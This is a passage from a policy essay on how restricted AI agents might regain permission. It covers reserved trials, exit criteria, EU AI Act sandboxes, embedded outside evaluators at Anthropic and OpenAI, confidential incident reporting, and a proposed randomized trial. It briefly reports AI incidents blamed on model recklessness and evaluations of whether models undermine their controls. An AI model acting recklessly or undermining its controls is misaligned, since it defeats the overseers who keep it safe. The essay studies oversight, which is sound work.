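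Even then, researchers could not tell from the records alone which restricted agents were safe, because companies tend to restrict the agents they have most reason to distrust. Researchers would have to test the agents soon after the restriction and again later, as models and safeguards changed. They would also need companies to share records of their failures. The people who told Reuters about the banks' new limits would not give their names, so an independent body would probably have to hold the data and publish only pooled results.

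## Interventions that could break a trap

Companies and regulators can act before such a dataset exists. Several measures that would break a trap are useful even where there is none, and some take little effort if overseers plan them when a restriction begins. Each removes a condition that a trap needs, but each could also put an unsafe system back into use.

### Reserved trials

A full stop can trap a safe system because it cuts off evidence of how the system performs. A reserved trial preserves some of that evidence by letting the system do a small, contained share of the work. The retailer in the earlier example could let the agent pay a random 5 percent of refunds under $50. A clerk would check each payment within a day, and software would end the trial if wrong payments reached a fixed sum. Each month the retailer would compare the error rate with the highest rate it will accept.

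If the retailer handles 10,000 such refunds a month, the agent pays 500 of them. If five of those are wrong, the measured error rate is 1 percent, but the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 2.3 percent. After three months with 15 errors in 1,500 payments, the range narrows to about 0.6 to 1.6 percent. A retailer willing to accept a 2 percent error rate then has good evidence that the agent meets that standard on small refunds, and the errors have cost it at most $750.

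Lenders and payment companies have used the same method. Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2010 on a South African lender that reconsidered a random selection of 787 applicants it had narrowly rejected. The extra loans left borrowers better off on average, and some evidence suggested that the loans were profitable, which the lender could not have learned from its existing customers. In a 2015 talk, Michael Manapat of the payments company Stripe described letting through a small random share of the payments that its fraud model would have blocked. If a company lets through 5 percent of such payments, each one represents 20 of them, so the company can estimate how many honest customers it is turning away.

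Random selection is important because clerks who choose the cases themselves may give the agent only easy ones. But it provides no evidence about cases excluded beforehand, such as the applicants the South African lender considered clearly unable to repay.

A reserved trial can lead an overseer to release an unsafe system if the overseer assumes that the results apply to larger or harder tasks. An agent that makes one ruinous mistake in 10,000 tasks, on average, has an 86 percent chance of completing 1,500 without one. Customers also have little reason to learn how to cheat an agent that handles only one refund in 20. The retailer should therefore raise the agent's share of refunds and the $50 limit in steps, and check each step as closely as the first.

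### Exit criteria and expiry dates

Some restrictions last because nobody has to decide whether to end them, and the developer doesn't know what evidence would be enough. An expiry date forces a decision. Exit criteria specify the evidence needed, which gives the developer a reason to pay for safety work. It has no such reason if it expects to stay restricted whatever it does.

On the day a restriction begins, the overseer can record which failure prompted it, what the system must do to regain permission, and who will test the system and when. On the test date, the overseer lifts, narrows or renews the restriction and gives its reasons.

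The FDA's rules for clinical holds come close to this. The agency must explain a hold in writing within 30 days of imposing it. Once the company has responded to every point, the agency has 30 days to answer. A hold doesn't lapse if the company does nothing. The deadlines may be part of the reason recent gene therapy holds were short.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set criteria for lifting its grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX but refused to commit to a timetable. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people, and cleared it to fly again 20 months later with new flight-control software and pilot training. In December 2019 the head of the FAA told Boeing that its schedule was unrealistic and could create the impression that the company was pushing the regulator to hurry. A fixed date for lifting the ban would have added to that pressure.

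In January 2024 a panel blew out of a newer 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing fault unrelated to the earlier crashes, so the 2020 exit criteria had not covered it. This time the FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month and tracked agreed quality measures before raising the limit to 42 in October 2025. Because Boeing's factories kept running under the limit, the agency kept receiving evidence.

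An expiry date is dangerous if the restriction ends when nobody acts. In the earlier example of one overseer, about one in seven stopped systems was safe. If the overseer had stopped 70 systems, automatic expiry would release 60 unsafe systems and ten safe ones. Even a fairly good test, one that passes 90 percent of safe systems and 20 percent of unsafe ones, would release 12 unsafe systems and nine safe ones. The share of unsafe systems it passes would have to fall to about 2 percent for roughly nine in ten released systems to be safe.

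Overseers also know least about a failure just after it happens. Anthropic first attributed its summer incidents mainly to test set-ups, but within six weeks it attributed them to recklessness in the models. Exit criteria written in July would probably have required little more than better-isolated test machines. An overseer should be free to change the criteria when it learns something new, but should have to say what it learned. It should also keep some of the test cases secret, because a developer that knows them all can train the system to pass them without making it safer.

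### Regulatory sandboxes

In a sandbox, a regulator lets a company test a product for a limited time under agreed conditions, monitors the test, and uses the results to decide what to allow. This is useful where the law stops people from gathering evidence, as it did with psychedelics.

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. A company that joins a sandbox agrees on a plan with the authority running it, and the plan can include testing in real conditions. The authority can suspend the tests if it finds a serious risk that can't be reduced. The company remains liable for damage to other people, but the authority does not fine it for breaking the Act if it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The authority then writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence when it seeks approval.

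The Digital Omnibus amendment moved the deadline for the sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before the earlier group's duties begin, less time than many sandbox tests take.

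The Act also allows some high-risk systems to be tested outside a sandbox. As adopted in 2024, it limits these tests to six months, with one possible extension of another six months. Participants must generally give informed consent, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

Regulators will learn more if they share their results. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lessons from individual companies are too weak to change the rules until other bodies collect and combine those lessons. It also warns against settling the details too early, since some legal uncertainty leaves room to find out which tests work. But a developer whose product is already restricted may see that uncertainty as a reason not to invest.

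Combining the lessons could be hard because many authorities are involved. In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) counted ten Irish agencies and departments that share responsibility for policing products under laws linked to the Act, and nine more bodies that protect fundamental rights. Lewis and colleagues recommend adapting the EU's open data practices so that authorities can learn from one another.

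The best measurements come from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a sandbox in 2016. In the first year it received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 firms ran tests. It reported in 2017 that about 90 percent of the firms in the first group that finished testing were moving towards a wider launch. Most of those that had tested under a restricted licence later obtained a full one.

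The authority had chosen promising firms, so many of them might have succeeded anyway. Giulio Cornelli and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing firms that entered the sandbox early with firms that entered later. They found that entering the sandbox raised the capital a firm obtained by about 15 percent and its chance of raising any by about 50 percent. This is good evidence that a sandbox helps firms attract money, which might have helped a company in Cruise's position. But neither study measured harm to customers or whether the regulator got better at telling safe products from unsafe ones.

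Investors and customers may also treat a place in a sandbox as an endorsement, which is risky if the sandbox excluded the people or conditions most likely to cause trouble. Under the 2024 text, a test outside a sandbox counted as approved if the authority did not answer within 30 days, unless national law required explicit permission. An overloaded authority could therefore let through a test that nobody had examined.

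### Outside evaluators with deep access

When a developer has lost a regulator's trust, its own test results may not persuade anyone. An outside evaluator can provide more credible evidence, and one working inside the company can see things that tests of a finished product miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also reveal little about whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model. Apollo Research sells this kind of work, but the argument is convincing.

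Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. Six METR employees can use the internal tools available to Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. METR publishes its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories.

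OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each has a separate task, according to OpenAI's descriptions quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

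Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the terms in more detail.

| Arrangement | Access | What the developer can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Six people, with access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Information in agreed categories, as Anthropic interprets them | Whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the findings depended on it |
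| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, on four questions about whether models undermine their controls | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions, and whether OpenAI declined to confirm what employees said |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |

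OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before the findings come out. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the finding is a reason to restrict a model, the model may stay in use in the meantime.

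OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have access like an employee's. Transluce says its access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such programmes, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

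Anthropic came across the transcripts containing its fourth cybersecurity incident while gathering material for METR's separate investigation of the incidents, so preparing for an outside check improved the company's own search. The agreement for that investigation lets Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR for an initial eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend.

METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early warning thresholds.

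Other people can check little of this work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the removals, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the missing material and accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. A regulator that relied on such a report to lift a restriction would have to trust METR's judgement or demand to see the evidence.

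Another problem is that while developers fund their own evaluations, an evaluator that wants its contract or access renewed has a reason to avoid offending the developer. OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot, although Transluce accepts no payment from it. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal for government support by 15 December.

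The main danger is that people will treat a narrow assessment as a general one. Transluce could publish a favourable report on OpenAI's released models while the most worrying results concerned an internal model. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would receive the full report, but the public would not. A regulator should therefore lift only the restrictions that an assessment covered.

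None of these agreements has yet ended a restriction, so it is unclear how well they would work against a trap. They are also far too expensive for most companies. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The retailer might instead share an evaluator with other companies that use similar agents. That evaluator would have to test the whole agent, because testing only the model can miss the effects of the software around it, as Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, pointed out in remarks reported by EconoTimes.

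### Confidential incident reports

A company with one restricted agent has few failures to learn from, and its staff may hide the ones they see. Confidential reporting can provide evidence from many companies. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers since 1976.

A crash in December 1974 showed why it was needed. A TWA flight hit a mountain near Washington, D.C., killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

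The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because NASA has no power to punish the people who report. A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a description of what happened. Analysts read it, contact the pilot if they need more detail, and remove identifying information. They then send warnings about urgent hazards and add selected reports to a public database.

Reporting also protects people from penalties. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

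- the violation was inadvertent
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years
- the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million in total. A similar system for AI could be useful even if people reported few of the failures they saw. Suppose 1,000 companies use refund agents, and each sees a particular dangerous failure once every ten years on average. That makes about 100 failures a year across all the companies, so if people reported only 5 percent of them, the system would still receive about five reports a year.

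However, it could not show how common the failure is. NASA warns users of its database that voluntary reports cannot show how often an event occurs. People report some kinds of event more than others, several people may report the same one, and NASA does not verify most accounts. If reports about an agent rise from 10 to 50, the agent may have become worse, more companies may be using it, or employees may have become more willing to report.

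A fall in reports is therefore a bad reason to lift a restriction. People may have stopped looking for problems, especially if the agent does most of its work unsupervised. Reports are more useful for deciding what to test. If five companies describe agents that misread policy changes, the retailer can add policy changes to its test suite and measure how often its own agent misreads them.

The aviation protections would also need to change to suit AI. A pilot mainly fears losing a licence, which the FAA controls. An engineer at an AI company may be more afraid of being fired or sued for revealing trade secrets, so a promise from a safety regulator would not be enough. If the protections also covered the company, it might report a serious defect just to avoid a penalty and then leave it unfixed. The aviation rules limit this problem by excluding deliberate violations and accidents.

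### The big push

If a trap has a threshold, each of these measures may help a little but still leave the system restricted. A big push funds several improvements at once. For AI oversight, these would be better monitoring, trained reviewers, realistic test environments and wider permission.

Each of these interventions is more useful when the others are in place. Suppose an agent's monitors flag half of its harmful actions, and reviewers recognise half of the flagged ones as harmful. Together they catch 25 percent. If the company improves either the monitors or the reviewers to 90 percent, they catch 45 percent. If it improves both, they catch 81 percent. If the company requires 70 percent before it restores permission, neither improvement is enough alone. Test environments let reviewers practise on rare failures, and wider permission then provides the real cases that keep them in practice.

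The speed of spending also matters. In the retailer example, the oversight score settles at 20 if it starts below 30 and at 60 otherwise. Suppose the score is 20 and the retailer can afford improvements worth 12 points in total. If it makes them all at once, the score jumps to 32, which is above the threshold, and continues towards 60. If it spreads them over a year at one point a month, the earlier gains fade before the later ones are added. The score peaks at about 27 and then falls back to 20.

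Without a threshold, slow spending works just as well. If the score moves toward 60 from any starting level, it recovers even with no extra money. After a year it would be about 49 without support, 52 if the retailer had spent everything at the start, and 56 if it had spread the spending out, because less of the effect of gradual spending would have worn off. After three years, all three scores would be above 59. The retailer could therefore spend a little at a time, see what worked, and stop if nothing did.

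No company seems to have tested a big push for oversight against a smaller effort. The nuclear industry made several improvements at once after Three Mile Island, as did Anthropic in the summer of 2026. Both were under strong outside pressure, and neither had a comparison group, so their results can't show whether half the effort would have achieved half as much.

A big push can also do more damage than the other measures, because it includes giving the agent wider permission. If a company widens permission before its new reviewers are ready, the agent can do harm that they miss. The company should start with monitoring and training, and widen permission only after reviewers have caught enough planted errors. If there is no high steady state, oversight will decline again when the money runs out, and by then customers and managers may depend on the agent and resist a new restriction.

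### A trial to distinguish a trap from slow recovery

Researchers could test whether a big push is necessary by randomly assigning restricted deployments to three groups. One group would get no support, and another would get a small amount, such as a few weeks of reviewer training. The third would get all four parts of the big push for six months. Researchers should randomize by company rather than by agent, because agents in the same company often share reviewers and software.

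The trial should include only deployments where any harm would be limited and reversible. A refund agent with a payment cap would qualify, but an agent that controls a chemical plant would not. The restriction should also have been in place for at least six months, so that the trial includes few systems that were about to recover anyway.

The researchers would take the same measurements in every group, before the support, at its end, and every few months for three years:

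- harms caught, measured with harmless planted errors as well as real ones
- false alarms, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every harm
- permitted autonomy

The experimenters should not tell reviewers how they did on the planted errors. That feedback would be a form of training, so the group meant to work without support would be receiving some.

The retailer's rule illustrates what each explanation predicts. Suppose every deployment starts with an oversight score of 20, which small support raises to 25 and large support raises to 35. Each cell gives the score one year and then three years after support ends.

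| Explanation | No support | Small support | Large support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap, with a threshold at 30 | 20, then 20 | 21, then 20 | 53, then 59 |
| Slow recovery towards 60 | 49, then 59 | 50, then 59 | 53, then 59 |
| Only a low steady state, at 20 | 20, then 20 | 21, then 20 | 24, then 20 |

The large-support group does equally well in a trap and in slow recovery. A company that tried only large support and saw its agent return to full use therefore could not tell whether it had escaped a trap. It would need to compare the other two groups, which stay behind in a trap but catch up in slow recovery.

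If the agents themselves are unsafe, large support should improve oversight without restoring permission. Reviewers would catch more planted errors and raise fewer false alarms, but they would also find more real failures, which would justify keeping the restriction. If the problem is recurring incidents, permission should return and then be lost again, each time for a new reason. If small and large support both produced lasting gains, the result would be harder to interpret. The threshold might be below 25, or some companies might have needed only a small start. The researchers would have to repeat the trial with less support.

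Real deployments will include both trapped and untrapped agents, so the trial will need more companies. Suppose 10 percent of restricted agents regain permission without support, and another 5 percent are in a trap that large support would end. The trial would need about 680 companies in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 15 percent. If a quarter of the agents were trapped, about 40 companies per group would be enough. Researchers could start with companies whose agents passed their latest tests but remain restricted, because traps should be more common among those agents.

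The trial also needs rules for stopping, fixed before it starts:

- An agent that causes a severe harm, or losses above its cap, returns to its earlier restriction the same day.
- If reviewers miss more planted errors than the agreed limit allows, the company narrows the agent's permission until they improve.
- If the developer changes the model or its tools, the agent goes back to supervised work until it passes the tests again.
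- An independent safety board compares harm in the three groups every month and can end the wider permission for the whole large-support group. It should act on early signs of harm without waiting for the level of proof that researchers would need to publish a finding.
- When support ends, the temporary permission ends too, unless the agent meets exit criteria that are the same for every group.

The last rule keeps an agent from working widely after its extra reviewers have left. It also makes the comparison fair. Without it, the large-support group could keep more autonomy just because nobody had taken it away. People who don't know a company's group should decide whether its agent meets the criteria.

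Researchers must keep following the agents that these rules stop and count them in their original groups, because dropping them would make large support look safer and more successful than it was. Some of these agents will be safe ones that had bad luck early on. The companies should keep testing the stopped agents under the restriction, because otherwise the trial could create the kind of trap it was meant to detect.
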